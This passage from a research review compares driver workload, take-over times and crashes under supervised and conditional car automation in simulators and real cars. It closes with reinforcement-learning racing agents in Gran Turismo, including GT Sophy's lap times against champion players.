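| Winding, after | 434 ms | 479 ms | 45 ms |

Practice more than halved the extra response time on the straight motorway but made almost no difference on the winding one. Strayer and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that experienced users pay less attention to the automated car when the road is easy. They reported that the difference between the roads was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests because they analysed about 58,000 responses from only 30 people and assumed that automation affected everyone equally.

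Brain recordings showed no difference between manual and automated driving before or after the loan. The researchers measured alpha waves again, along with theta waves at the front of the head, which usually grow stronger with mental effort. These signals may not be sensitive enough to detect a difference in workload. Theta was clearly stronger when people drove than when they sat in a parked car, but it did not differ between the two motorways, even though response times did.

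Cameras recorded the participants on their commutes, with no researcher in the car. Participants used the automation more than 70% of the time, though less when driving was demanding. As the weeks passed, the car gave them more warnings and they did more things unrelated to driving. These activities also increased in manual driving, so automation may not have been the cause. Participants looked no more tired or restless with automation than without it.

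The drivers said in surveys that automation made driving less stressful, and this benefit grew over the weeks. As with the Dutch Tesla owners, their response times still showed some extra mental workload despite this benefit.

### Very low and very high ratings

Some first-time users have reported very little workload. Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Acclimatizing to automation*, had nine people follow another car on British motorways in a Tesla with Autopilot engaged. Each person made two drives of about 32 minutes, and on one of them also pressed a button whenever they passed under a bridge. The average NASA-TLX score was 19, falling from 21 on the first drive to 16 on the second.

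Three of the nine drivers account for most of that fall. Heart rate dropped more consistently, in eight of the nine drivers and by about five beats a minute on average, but it also falls over time in manual driving. The experiment had no manual drive for comparison, so although workload was low with automation, it doesn't show that automation lowered workload.

The drivers were also unusual because they worked for a car company, had advanced driver training and had driven various supercars. They had little to decide, because the car ahead set the pace and the route. An earlier Tesla experiment by Eriksson and colleagues, with 12 test drivers, also found an average workload score of 19.

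Other first-time users have found automation harder than driving manually. According to Stapel and colleagues, drivers in a 2016 road test by Banks and Stanton rated their workload at 42 in an automated prototype and 27 when driving manually. But they used the automation for only nine minutes, while answering an interviewer's questions and trying a system that suggested when to overtake. In a 2023 British experiment in real traffic, Kim, Revell and colleagues also found higher workload ratings with Level 2 cars, but all eight participants were members of the project team.

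In 2021, Várhelyi and colleagues reported no difference in perceived workload between manual driving and Level 3 automation on a German motorway, although conditional automation should relieve drivers more than lower levels do. This appears to be the test near Wolfsburg, where the prototype's lane changes often caused conflicts. If so, that could explain the result, because few people would relax in such a car. The test also had so few drivers that it could have missed a moderate fall in workload.

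### The same car with and without the duty to watch

Researchers can isolate the effect of having to monitor by keeping the automation the same and changing only what they ask of the driver. Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023) did almost exactly this in *From Driver to Supervisor*, on a private test track in Germany. Thirty people with no experience of automated cars each made three drives of about 17 minutes in a Volkswagen Golf, in varying order: one manual, one with supervised automation and one with conditional automation.

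The automated car followed the same path at the same speed at both levels. On the Level 2 drive, participants had to supervise it constantly and correct any failure. On the Level 3 drive, the researchers told them they could relax unless the car signalled them to take over, which it never did. The only other difference was that the car drifted slowly out of its lane once during the Level 2 drive, and six participants failed to notice.

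Participants rated conditional automation as significantly less demanding than manual driving or supervised automation, which they rated about the same. Averaging the six NASA-TLX scales gives scores of 27 for manual driving, 29 for supervised automation and 15 for conditional automation, assuming the scales ran from 0 to 20.

Even physical demand was not significantly lower with supervised automation than in manual driving, although the car did all the steering. Participants may have been tense or ready to grab the wheel. Supervised automation was also more frustrating than conditional automation, perhaps partly because of the lane drift.

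The result is good evidence that having to monitor the car removes much of the relief automation could bring. But it probably exaggerates how restful a Level 3 car would be in traffic. The track had no ordinary traffic, the car never went faster than 50 km/h, and nobody had to take over in a hurry. Being told to relax may also have led people to give lower ratings.

### What the brain signals mean

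Figalová and colleagues also recorded participants' brain responses to sounds. They played a series of beeps through headphones, with occasional unexpected sounds such as laughter or a helicopter, and told participants to ignore them all. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a response called the P3a about a third of a second after an unexpected sound. A larger P3a means the sound drew more attention.

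The response averaged 1.44 microvolts in manual driving, 1.05 with supervised automation and 0.92 with conditional automation. Both automated averages were significantly lower than the manual one.

Researchers usually take a smaller P3a as a sign of higher mental load, because people who are mentally busy have less attention left for irrelevant sounds. On that interpretation, conditional automation was the most demanding condition, although participants rated it the least demanding. Figalová and colleagues suggest another explanation. Drivers need to know what is happening around the car, so they may listen to their surroundings more than people whose car is driving itself.

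This explanation fits conditional automation well, since participants were allowed to relax. With supervised automation, it is less clear whether monitoring used up their attention or they had begun to ignore the outside world. The second would be more worrying, because a supervising driver may need to hear a horn or a siren.

Simulator results are mixed. Several studies found the opposite pattern, with a larger P3a in automated than in manual driving, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that automation frees attention. But Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017), in *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, found that a closely related brain signal, the P3, was weaker with supervised automation. They measured it while 20 participants pressed a button whenever they heard a high-pitched tone. Participants also rated the automated drives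 as less mentally demanding, and the researchers concluded that the drivers were underloaded.

Supervised automation therefore weakened the brain's response to sounds in both the Swedish simulator and the German car, but lowered the ratings only in the simulator. The weaker response shows that drivers paid less attention to the sounds, but not where the rest of their attention went.

### Why the studies disagree

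The ratings are easier to compare side by side. The Dutch figures here are averages of the two roads.

| Drivers and setting | Manual | Automated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla owners, Dutch motorways | 40 | 17 | −23 |
| Newcomers, Dutch motorways | 36 | 34 | −2 |
| Newcomers supervising, test track | 27 | 29 | +2 |
| Newcomers free to relax, test track | 27 | 15 | −12 |
| First-time users of the 2016 prototype, road | 27 | 42 | +15 |

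Real danger may explain why these results differ from those in simulators, where people can safely relax as soon as the automation starts to steer. Stapel and colleagues suspect that this is why simulator studies find large reductions in workload even among newcomers. In their own experiment, newcomers gave Autopilot an average trust score of 68 out of 100, compared with 85 among owners. The extra nervousness in Utah also fits this explanation.

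However, danger cannot be the whole explanation. Drivers in Heikoop and colleagues' study rated their workload at 19 in real traffic, while participants in a similar simulator experiment by the same researchers averaged 28. The test track was also far safer than a motorway, yet newcomers there found supervising the automation as demanding as driving.

The duty to monitor explains that last result better. The 2014 meta-analysis may have found a large reduction in workload partly because it pooled people who had to supervise the car with people who did not. Stapel and colleagues identified six of its automated conditions as Level 2 and found a reduction of 13.5 points in those, compared with 21 overall.

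Experience seems to change drivers' workload ratings more than the workload itself. Dutch owners gave much lower ratings than newcomers but did not respond faster to the tones. Drivers in Utah became less stressed with practice, but their extra response time shrank on only one of the two roads. Owners may have learned an easier way to supervise, or they may worry less.

Stapel and colleagues describe a road experiment with similar results, in which drivers did a visual task in a Volvo with and without Level 2 automation. With automation, drivers rated their mental effort lower (67, against 79 without it) but made more mistakes on the task. When the automation was on, drivers who owned such a car took longer looks at the task, but they did no better at it than newcomers. Another group found that, in slow, congested traffic, drivers accustomed to adaptive cruise control did more side tasks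 with automation than without it. Automation may therefore free some attention when traffic is slow and the drivers know the system.

The measures also capture different things. A comfortable driver may give a low NASA-TLX score while still concentrating. Response times depend partly on how much attention drivers choose to give the road, and the Dutch researchers had told their participants to prioritize the road. Slower responses with automation may therefore mean that participants were supervising conscientiously, not that supervising requires more attention than driving.

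The response times are the better guide for people deciding whether they can safely use a phone. They provide no evidence that supervising a Level 2 car frees attention for other tasks, even when supervising feels easy.

### A questionnaire for automated cars

Some researchers think the NASA-TLX is out of date. Mosaferchi, Mortezapour and colleagues (2025), in *AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs*, point out that it comes from aviation in the 1980s and measures the workload of a task as a whole. A driving version from 2008, the Driving Activity Load Index, adds questions about what drivers see and hear but was designed for manual driving. Neither covers the work that automation creates, such as understanding what the car is doing or being ready to take over.

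The AV-TLX is a questionnaire for Level 3 cars. People rate their agreement with 19 statements on a seven-point scale. The statements cover eight areas, including physical demand, frustration, safety concerns and interaction with the car. Some deal with problems that manual drivers do not have, such as repeated take-over requests or feeling that they have no meaningful role. The time-pressure section covers whether drivers had enough time to take over. Researchers can report one total score, a score for each area, or separate scores for take-overs and automated driving.

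Mosaferchi and colleagues drew up the questions from earlier research and discussions with seven experts. Nine experts then judged whether each question was necessary, relevant and clear, and the researchers cut the list from 23 questions to 19.

Twenty-five students tested the AV-TLX, a workload questionnaire, in a simulator at the University of Salerno. They spent 15 minutes switching between automated and manual driving, and solved a puzzle on a tablet while the car drove itself. Their answers were consistent, with a reliability score of 0.86 out of 1. Their AV-TLX totals had a correlation of 0.6 with their NASA-TLX scores, so the two questionnaires shared about 36% of their variation.

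That is a reasonable result for a new questionnaire meant to measure something similar but not identical. However, its sections on time pressure and performance barely correlated with the NASA-TLX scales of the same name. Mosaferchi and colleagues explain that their questions concern the take-over and the side activity, while the NASA-TLX covers the whole drive.

They also argue that the average scores agree with earlier studies, but this evidence is weak. They convert their average of 3.17 out of 7 to 45 out of 100, close to the NASA-TLX average of 42. But the scale starts at 1, not 0, so the equivalent is 36. They also cite Figalová and colleagues' results as about 55 for manual driving and 30 for automated driving. Those figures would be correct only if the ratings were on a ten-point scale, and the published ratings vary too widely for that. On a 20-point scale, the scores are about half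 as high.

The students filled in the AV-TLX only once, after the whole session, so the test did not show whether the questionnaire can distinguish an easy automated drive from a hard one. The AV-TLX is not designed for Level 2, where people must supervise continuously and where ratings and side-task results conflict most. Many of its questions make no sense to someone driving manually, so it cannot replace the NASA-TLX in comparisons between manual and automated driving.

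## 2017 to 2026: take-overs and crashes repeated outside the simulator

Take-over times, like workload ratings, changed when researchers moved from simulators to real cars. On a British motorway, drivers took back control about 1.5 seconds sooner than in a simulator. On a Swedish test track, drivers who had several seconds' notice handled hazards about as well after automated driving as without it. But in the largest of these test-track experiments, 76 drivers supervised the automation for half an hour before it failed to respond to an obstacle, and 21 of them hit the obstacle although they were watching the road.

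### Older tests with manual driving

Researchers compared simulators with real cars long before they studied automation. In 1982, Blaauw compared a fixed-base simulator with an instrumented car. The simulator had both relative and absolute validity for speed control, but only relative validity for lane-keeping, because drivers were worse at perceiving sideways movement in it. In 2002, Godley and colleagues found that drivers slowed down for rumble strips in a similar pattern in the simulator and the car, but their speeds differed, so the simulator again had relative but not absolute validity.

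Later results are mixed. Pipkorn's *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (2022) cites a 2019 review by Wynne and colleagues as evidence that several validation studies failed to reproduce simulator findings in real cars. *Assessing the Effectiveness of a Dynamic Driving Simulator for ADAS Development* (Wei, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Lobjois and colleagues in which a low-cost simulator matched real driving well on speed, but less consistently on how much attention drivers needed to handle the car.

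Blaauw, Godley and Lobjois did not compare crashes, so their work does not show whether people who crash in a simulator also crash more on the road. This is hard to test because real crashes are rare. At four police-reported crashes per million miles, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year has one about every 25 years. A five-year study of 100 such drivers would record only about 20 crashes.

### Taking back control on a British motorway

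Eriksson, Banks and Stanton were among the first to compare take-over times in a simulator with those on the road (Eriksson, 2017, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*). Twenty-six people took part in the simulator study (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, 2017, *Over to You, Automation*). Another 12 drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on the M40 and M42 motorways.

Every 30 to 45 seconds, a recorded voice asked the driver to take control or hand it back to the car. No hazard followed, and the researchers told participants to respond only when they felt it was safe.

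| | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Taking back control, median | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Taking back control, fastest | 1.97 s | 1.21 s |
| Taking back control, slowest | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |
| Handing over control, median | 4.20 s | 3.18 s |

The controls may explain part of the difference. In the simulator, drivers had to find a button on a touchscreen in the middle of the dashboard, while in the Tesla they could brake, turn the wheel or push a lever beside it. The motorway drivers had also taken extra driver training and had used other driver-assistance systems. Eriksson thinks these differences matter less than whether people are driving on a real road or in a simulator, because earlier experiments found that people also operate ordinary dashboard controls faster on the road.

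Eriksson argues that the simulator nevertheless has relative validity, because the two sets of take-over times correlated at 0.97. But the two groups were different people, and the researchers sorted each group's times from fastest to slowest before correlating them. Two sorted lists nearly always correlate strongly, so the 0.97 shows only that the times were spread out in a similar way.

A better test is to compare two conditions in each setting. In the simulator, taking back control took 0.36 seconds longer than handing it over, while on the motorway it took 0.10 seconds less. Both differences are small, so they are only weak evidence against relative validity. Comparing a larger effect would have been more useful. Reading a magazine raised the median take-over time in the simulator to 6.06 seconds, but the motorway drivers did not do a reading task.

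The slowest responses matter more for safety than the median. Even on the motorway, one driver took more than 15 seconds to take over. Eriksson recommends designing for the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles rather than for the average driver.

### Does a longer automated drive make people drive worse?

Simulator experiments have had mixed results on whether people drive worse after a long period of automation. Drivers did worse after an hour than after 10 minutes in one experiment, and worse after 50 minutes than after 25 in another. A third experiment compared about 5 minutes with 20 and found no effect on driving.

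In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022) tested 17 Volvo employees on a test track near Gothenburg. During the automated periods, a hidden driver in the back seat controlled the car while the participant played a game on a tablet. This Wizard-of-Oz technique lets researchers test automation that does not exist yet.

Participants followed another car at up to 70 km/h to a simulated road-work zone, where they had to steer between cones. They drove through it once for practice, once more manually, and then twice after automated driving, once after 4.5 minutes and once after 14. Half had the longer period first. The take-over request came 9 to 11 seconds before they reached the first cone, but the car ahead hid the cones for another 5 to 7 seconds.

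| | Manual | After 4.5 minutes | After 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-over time | – | 2.91 s | 3.53 s |
| Time to collision when steering began | 3.01 s | 3.37 s | 3.19 s |
| Highest speed | 65 km/h | 68 km/h | 68 km/h |
| Highest sideways acceleration | 1.28 m/s² | 1.47 m/s² | 1.57 m/s² |
| Drivers who hit a cone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Take-overs were slower after the longer period mainly because some drivers had trouble switching the automation off. This required holding down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds, and after 14 minutes, four of the 17 drivers let go too early and had to try again. Without those four, the average was 3.12 seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the drivers had forgotten the procedure or were absorbed in the game, and doubt that they were tired.

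The length of the automated drive did not clearly affect how people drove among the cones. This agrees with the simulator experiment that used automated drives of similar length, and it does not contradict the two that found worse driving after 50 or 60 minutes.

After taking over from automation, people drove slightly faster and turned more sharply than in manual driving, but nobody came close to the sideways acceleration of an emergency swerve, which Pipkorn and colleagues put at about 4 metres per second squared. Automation raised the highest sideways acceleration by 15% to 23%, compared with 70% in one simulator experiment. In another simulator experiment, average acceleration doubled or tripled.

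Drivers on the test track also began to steer earlier after automation, whereas drivers in simulators usually act later. Practice may explain this, because everyone had driven through the cones twice before using the automation. The timing of the take-over request probably matters too. In the simulator experiments that Happee and colleagues analysed, the request sounded just as the obstacle came into view. A manual driver could act at once, but a driver who had been using automation had to get ready first. On the test track, most drivers had their hands on the wheel and the automation off before they saw the cones.

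Part of the delay in simulators may therefore be the time drivers take to move their hands and feet, rather than a loss of attention or skill. Pipkorn and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from the timing and how much from using a real car.

### Watching the obstacle and hitting it

People who supervise automation may get no request to take over. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Pipkorn later analysed the responses of 76 people who had supervised a nearly perfect Level 2 system for 30 minutes, again with a hidden driver at the controls. The car ahead then changed lanes and revealed either a stuffed garbage bag or an inflatable car. The automation did not react to the object or give a warning.

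*How do we know the driver is in the loop* (Ljung Aust, 2020) reports that 21 of 76 drivers crashed, or 28% (95% confidence interval 18% to 39%).

The drivers were paying attention to the road, and all but one of the 76 looked surprised when the object appeared. Some of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and others did so too late or were slow to steer. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not make them steer sooner. The inflatable car surprised people earlier than the bag did, but they did not steer earlier to avoid it.

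Every driver who crashed had reported high trust in the automation and said in an interview after the drive that they had expected the car to avoid the object. Drivers who did not crash had either been unsure whether it would act or had not expected it to. The link between high trust and crashing supports the crashed drivers' account, although they may have been looking for an excuse.

In 1995, Lena Nilsson had attributed similar simulator crashes to mistaken expectations, and these results fit that explanation better than one based on sleepiness. They do not rule out underload, because someone can look at an object without thinking about what to do. After the car had driven faultlessly for half an hour, people may also have come to expect it to cope.

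### The same obstacle after a take-over request

Pipkorn used the same scene to test conditional automation. Participants could stop watching the road for 30 minutes, and then the car asked them to take over 18 or 9 seconds before they would reach the object. Nobody crashed in these groups or in a comparison group that drove with ACC.

With 18 seconds' notice, drivers usually began to brake earlier than the ACC group, often before the object was visible, so the delay seen in simulators disappeared. With nine seconds' notice, they responded slightly later than the ACC group, even though they had about six seconds to prepare before the car ahead moved away, but this delay caused no crashes.

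People who had been free to ignore the road did better than people who had been watching it. Pipkorn attributes this to the request, which made it clear who was responsible. Once drivers had switched the automation off, they knew the car would not avoid the object for them, whereas the supervising drivers could still hope that it would.

This comparison is less certain than one within a single experiment, because the supervising drivers took part in a separate test. The request alerted people, gave them time and ended the automation, so the experiments do not show which of these prevented the crashes. They also do not show what happens when a car gives less notice. Pipkorn argues that until cars can give enough notice, manufacturers should offer nothing more advanced than supervised automation.

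### Autopilot and manual driving compared

Wiggerich's *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments* describes a German test-track experiment that, unlike the supervision experiment, included a group that drove manually. All 39 participants drove a Tesla Model 3, 20 with Autopilot and 19 manually. None had used driver-assistance systems such as ACC before.

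Participants followed another car around a 1.6-kilometre circuit for about 30 minutes, at up to 60 km/h. An experimenter then placed a crash target in the lane while each participant was elsewhere on the circuit. The driver in front swerved around the target when only about 15 metres away from it. Autopilot could not avoid the target from that distance, even with automatic emergency braking.

| | Manual | Autopilot |
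|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 19 | 20 |
| Collisions | 0 | 3 |
| Average minimum time to collision | 3.79 s | 1.26 s |
| Drivers with a minimum below 1 second | 0% | 50% |

The evidence for a difference in collisions is weak. Wiggerich reports a p-value of 0.079 from a chi-squared test, but that test is unreliable with only three crashes, and an exact test gives 0.23. The 15% crash rate has a confidence interval of 3% to 38%, so it is consistent with the 28% crash rate in the Swedish experiment.

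The difference in safety margins is much clearer and very unlikely to be due to chance. All the drivers had their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, so the usual driver-monitoring systems would probably have detected nothing wrong.

Manual drivers did better largely because they acted before the emergency. The track curved, so drivers could see the target several seconds before the car ahead swerved. Many manual drivers slowed down and left a bigger gap, and some changed lanes before the car ahead did. Most Autopilot drivers waited for the car to deal with the problem or warn them. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator experiment, also found that most manual drivers acted in anticipation of hazards, while those supervising the automation responded later and came closer to a collision.

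The following distance may account for some of the difference on the track. Autopilot was on its closest setting, while manual drivers chose their own distance and could increase it by easing off the accelerator. Autopilot drivers had to either press a button several times or brake, and braking switched the system off. Autopilot may therefore have left drivers less time to correct its mistake, as ACC may have in the Jaguar simulator experiment, where it followed much more closely than people did. This is still a drawback of using the system, but a longer following distance could reduce it even if drivers were no more attentive.

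### Take-overs in real traffic

Researchers cannot safely put obstacles in front of drivers on public roads, but they can test how drivers respond to a request to take over. Pipkorn tested 30 people on roads near Gothenburg, again with a hidden driver in the back. Each person received four requests during a one-hour drive, each after five or six minutes of automation. Between requests, they could do what they liked.

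Everyone switched the automation off within ten seconds. People looking at a phone or something similar when the request came were slower at every step than those looking at the road. Simulator experiments had found the same effect.

Drivers took longer to give the road their full attention. They did not look ahead as much as in manual driving until 15 seconds after the request. The request appeared on the instrument panel, and in 72% of cases drivers looked there first. In about 5% of cases, they switched the automation off without having looked at the road ahead. Merat and colleagues had also found in a simulator that drivers who had been looking away needed more than ten seconds to return their attention to the road. Take-over time alone does not measure how slowly attention returns or whether drivers look at the road before switching the automation off.

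Estimates of how long drivers need to steady the car are harder to compare. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, analysed 704 take-overs from two simulator experiments and found that steering settled after about eight seconds and speed after eight to ten. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a test on German motorways in which drivers steadied the car within five seconds.

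Real cars may be easier to control, but the routes also differed greatly. In the simulator, the car handed over control at pedestrian crossings, at a complicated junction, near a school and for parking, so much of the steering in those first eight seconds may have been necessary. Gruden and colleagues also counted steering as settled only when it no longer differed statistically from any later period. With hundreds of take-overs, even a small difference would be detectable and would lengthen the measured settling time.

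### Why the setting matters

Weak or missing motion cues may lead simulator drivers to turn the wheel too far, which could explain their harsher manoeuvres after take-overs. But those drivers were also usually travelling at more than 100 km/h with about seven seconds to avoid a crash, while the participants on the Swedish track drove more slowly and had more notice.

Perceived risk may matter too. Eriksson suggests that drivers responded faster on the motorway because the danger was greater. Test tracks fall between simulators and motorways, because the car is real but the obstacles are soft and there is no other traffic. Even so, 21 of the 76 supervising drivers did not act in time when their real car was heading towards a solid-looking object.

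Drivers' expectations can matter as much as where they are. The motorway drivers were waiting for another request every 30 to 45 seconds, so their median of 3.08 seconds is a poor guide to how quickly someone would take over after an hour of automated driving. Professional test drivers in Google's prototypes responded to failures on public roads in an average of 0.84 seconds, according to 2015 figures that Eriksson quotes. By contrast, drivers in San Francisco who had no experience or training took much longer to take over than those in Gothenburg. The obstacles on the Swedish and German tracks tested surprise better because each driver met only one, after half an hour in which nothing went wrong.

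Safety drivers make road experiments possible but limit what researchers can learn from them. On the British motorway, a safety driver sat in the passenger seat, ready to tell the driver to take over or to stop the car. A good safety driver prevents crashes that researchers would otherwise count. Participants may also feel less responsible with an expert beside them, which would make supervision look more dangerous than it is for someone driving alone.

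Simulator sickness may bias results in two ways. When people drop out, as some did in Miles and Strybel's experiment, those who remain may not be typical drivers. Others may stay but drive worse, as Klüver and colleagues (cited by Wei and colleagues) found among people with simulator sickness.

Everyone in Pipkorn's four real-car experiments worked for Volvo, although not on automated driving. Employees might trust their company's car more than other people would, which could have raised the crash rate among those supervising it.

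To separate these influences, researchers would need to run the same take-over experiment in a simulator and on a track, with the same speed, warning and hazard, as Pipkorn recommends. The British motorway comparison came close, but it had different controls and no hazard.

### The same software in a simulator and a car

Wei and colleagues made a closely matched comparison between a real car and a simulator, although they did not study take-overs. Twenty-two professional drivers rated two steering systems, first in the car on a test track and then in an advanced moving simulator in Kempten, Germany, which ran the same control software. One system steers the car back when it drifts towards the edge of the lane, and the other keeps it in the centre.

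The drivers gave similar overall ratings in both settings for safety, performance and how the systems interacted with them. Only three of the more detailed ratings differed significantly. In the simulator, the system that prevents drifting felt weaker and was easier to override, and the lane-centring system behaved more consistently. Drivers said the lane-centring system in the real car steered differently on the left and right. The researchers suspect this was because the real road, unlike the simulated one, sloped sideways.

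Sudden sideways movements also tended to feel milder in the simulator. Its platform has limited room to move, so the software scaled sideways motion down to 75% and let sustained forces fade. The difference would matter more in an emergency swerve than in the gentle corrections that Wei and colleagues tested.

The paper concludes that the simulator has absolute validity for most of the ratings. That is too strong, because a study of 22 people can easily miss a moderate difference, and several of the non-significant differences were moderate. Everyone also drove the real car first, so they may have remembered their ratings and repeated them in the simulator.

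For the three ratings that differed, the researchers claim relative validity because drivers who gave higher scores in the car also gave higher scores in the simulator. But this could happen because some people give higher scores in general. Showing that drivers prefer the same one of two systems in both settings would be more convincing. The results support using simulators to develop steering assistance, but they do not show whether a simulator predicts how people respond when that assistance fails.

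### Which findings carried over

The table compares the main simulator findings with the evidence from real cars, including the earlier results on workload and journey time.

| Finding in simulators | Evidence from real cars | Did it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Manual drivers slow down in a consistent pattern for rumble strips | Same pattern, different speeds | Yes, but not the exact values |
| Taking back control without a hazard takes about 4.6 seconds | About 3.1 seconds on a motorway | No, drivers were faster |
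| Looking at another task delays the take-over | Same effect in Swedish traffic | Yes |
| Drivers need more than ten seconds to return their full attention to the road | About 15 seconds in Swedish traffic | Yes |
| Drivers respond later to hazards after a take-over than in manual driving | Little or no delay when the request came well before the hazard appeared | Not so far, but the timing differed |
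| People drive worse after 50 to 60 minutes of automation | No clear effect after 14 minutes | Untested for longer periods |
| Supervising drivers respond late when automation misses a hazard | Much smaller safety margins with Autopilot than in manual driving | Yes |
| Supervising drivers crash more often than manual drivers | 3 of 20 crashed with Autopilot and 0 of 19 without | Probably, but the sample was small |
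| Drivers may crash more after a take-over request than in manual driving | No crashes in either condition on the test track | Unresolved |
| Supervised automation lowers workload ratings | Large reduction for Tesla owners, little or none for most newcomers | Partly |
| Journeys take longer with automation | Mixed results from 12 drivers in Germany | Unresolved |
| Some drivers crash more than others | None of these studies compared simulator crashes with drivers' real crash records | Untested here |

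## 2021 to 2026: automated racing drivers against champions on lap time

In the Leeds motorway experiment, automated journeys took longer partly because the researchers set the car's speed. On a race track, a person and a program can each drive the same kind of car as fast as possible, and nobody has to supervise or take over. In the racing game Gran Turismo Sport, programs have beaten the best human players' lap times. In real racing cars, a former Formula 1 driver was about 1.6 seconds a lap faster than the software in November 2025.

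### Learning a fast lap by trial and error

In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to drive using numbers instead of a picture of the road. The numbers include the car's speed and acceleration, its angle to the centre line, its distance to the edge of the track in 13 directions, and how sharply the track bends between 1.0 and 2.8 seconds ahead. The network outputs a steering angle and a single command to accelerate or brake.

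Nobody showed the program how to drive. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more. Lap time itself makes a poor reward, because it arrives only once a lap and does not show which of the many commands helped. The researchers therefore rewarded progress at every step:

reward = distance gained along the centre line − c × speed² (subtracted only while the car is touching a wall)

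The constant c sets how much a collision matters compared with progress. Later rewards also counted for less. With the faster of the two cars, a metre gained five seconds later counted about 40% as much as one gained immediately. This discouraged braking, which loses ground at once and gains it back only later. Without the wall penalty, the program did not brake for sharp bends and scraped round them against the wall. With a fixed penalty for each contact, it either drove as if there were no penalty or stopped the car and stayed there. A penalty that grew with the square of the speed solved both problems.

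The program trained on four PlayStations, each running 20 cars in real time. After 56 to 73 hours and an average of about 950,000 simulated kilometres, it was faster than every human in the comparison.

| Car and track | Program | Fastest player | Median player | Number of players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audi, first track | 75.913 s | 76.062 s | 82.300 s | 52,303 |
| Mazda, first track | 99.408 s | 99.445 s | 107.259 s | 28,083 |
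| Audi, second track | 126.701 s | 127.319 s | 133.980 s | 52,335 |

The program beat the fastest players' lap times by less than 0.5%. Its lap times also varied far less, with a standard deviation of 0.015 seconds over ten laps, compared with 0.48 seconds for a driver from the top 1% of players.

The players' times are personal bests, which exclude laps that ended in a crash, so they are a poor measure of how often a player crashes. One leading player told Fuchs and colleagues that he could technically follow the program's line, but would hit the wall in 999 attempts out of 1,000.

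### GT Sophy against three champions

Sony's next program, GT Sophy, also had to race against other cars. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*. GT Sophy received a map of the track covering about the next six seconds of travel, and the load and slip angle of each tyre. In races, it also received the position, speed and acceleration of nearby cars. It issued commands ten times a second.

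The researchers again rewarded progress along the track, and subtracted points for leaving the track, hitting walls and, on two of the three tracks, sliding the tyres. GT Sophy was faster than 95% of players within a day or two, but took at least nine more days to gain the last few tenths of a second. By then it had driven for over 45,000 hours, or more than five years.

In July 2021, three of the world's top players tried to beat GT Sophy's lap times. They could see a "ghost" of its car on the track as they drove.

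| Track | Player | Player's best | GT Sophy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Trail Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 s | 106.417 s | 1.547 s |
| Lago Maggiore | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 s | 114.249 s | 0.217 s |
| Circuit de la Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 s | 193.080 s | 1.808 s |

GT Sophy gained most in the hardest corners. Fraga often caught up slightly by braking later, but then could not take the corner as fast. Jones noticed a similar pattern and said watching the ghost had taught her what to prioritise. Gallo later improved to 114.181 seconds, faster than the lap that had beaten him. But GT Sophy's average over 100 laps of that track was about as fast as the best recorded human lap.

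### Was the contest fair?

People had to judge distance and speed from a screen, while both programs received exact values. GT Sophy could also detect cars behind it as precisely as those in front. The players had the advantage of seeing kerbs and the surface beyond the edge of the track, changing gear themselves and adjusting the controls more smoothly. When Fuchs and colleagues limited how quickly their program could move the steering and pedals to what a person could manage with a gaming wheel, its lap times barely changed.

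The program that Fuchs and colleagues trained differed from human players most obviously in reaction time, responding in about 4 milliseconds compared with roughly 200 for a person. To test how much it relied on fast reactions, they added delays without retraining it. With a delay of 20 milliseconds, it still beat the fastest player. With 50, it lost 0.3 seconds, which put its time among those of the ten best humans. With 100, it braked too late for the sharpest bend, hit the wall and lost 1.4 seconds. With 150, it often hit the edge of the track and lost more than six seconds, making it about as slow as the median player.

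Wurman and colleagues found that fast reactions were not essential. When they retrained GT Sophy with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds, it still beat the best human times on the Maggiore track. Since the track never changes, a program can learn to compensate for a delay by acting earlier. The first program could not adjust because it had learned to drive without a delay.

The retraining result is good evidence that superhuman lap times do not depend on superhuman reactions, but it applies only to driving alone, because a driver cannot learn in advance exactly when another car will brake.

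The program's exact measurements are harder to rule out as an explanation. When Fuchs and colleagues added random errors of up to 2% to its inputs, it still beat the fastest player. With errors of up to 9%, it was slower but stayed on the track. But random errors only roughly imitate the limits of human vision, because a person has to work out the car's position from an image. *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses image-based input, which is closer to the human task, and claims expert rather than superhuman performance.

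### Why racing other people was harder

GT Sophy won all three time trials at the July event but lost the team race there to human players, 86–70. Four copies of it raced four leading Japanese players on the three tracks, with points for finishing positions and double points at Sarthe.

Wurman and colleagues had trouble turning racing etiquette into a reward. Some contact between cars is acceptable, and human stewards decide from the context who deserves a penalty. The game records that two cars have touched, but not whose fault it was. When the researchers tried to assign blame automatically, stewards and test drivers found the driving much too aggressive. The researchers eventually penalised GT Sophy for every collision, whoever caused it, with extra penalties for running into the car in front. At Sarthe, raising the general penalty made GT Sophy timid, so they added another penalty for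 collisions that were likely to be its fault.

Practising against copies of itself also left GT Sophy badly prepared for people. A person may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than the program would, and a following car that does not allow for this will hit them. The researchers therefore mixed older versions of the program and the game's slower built-in drivers into the training. They also set up situations that might occur only once or twice in a race, such as passing an opponent who stays on the left of a long straight.

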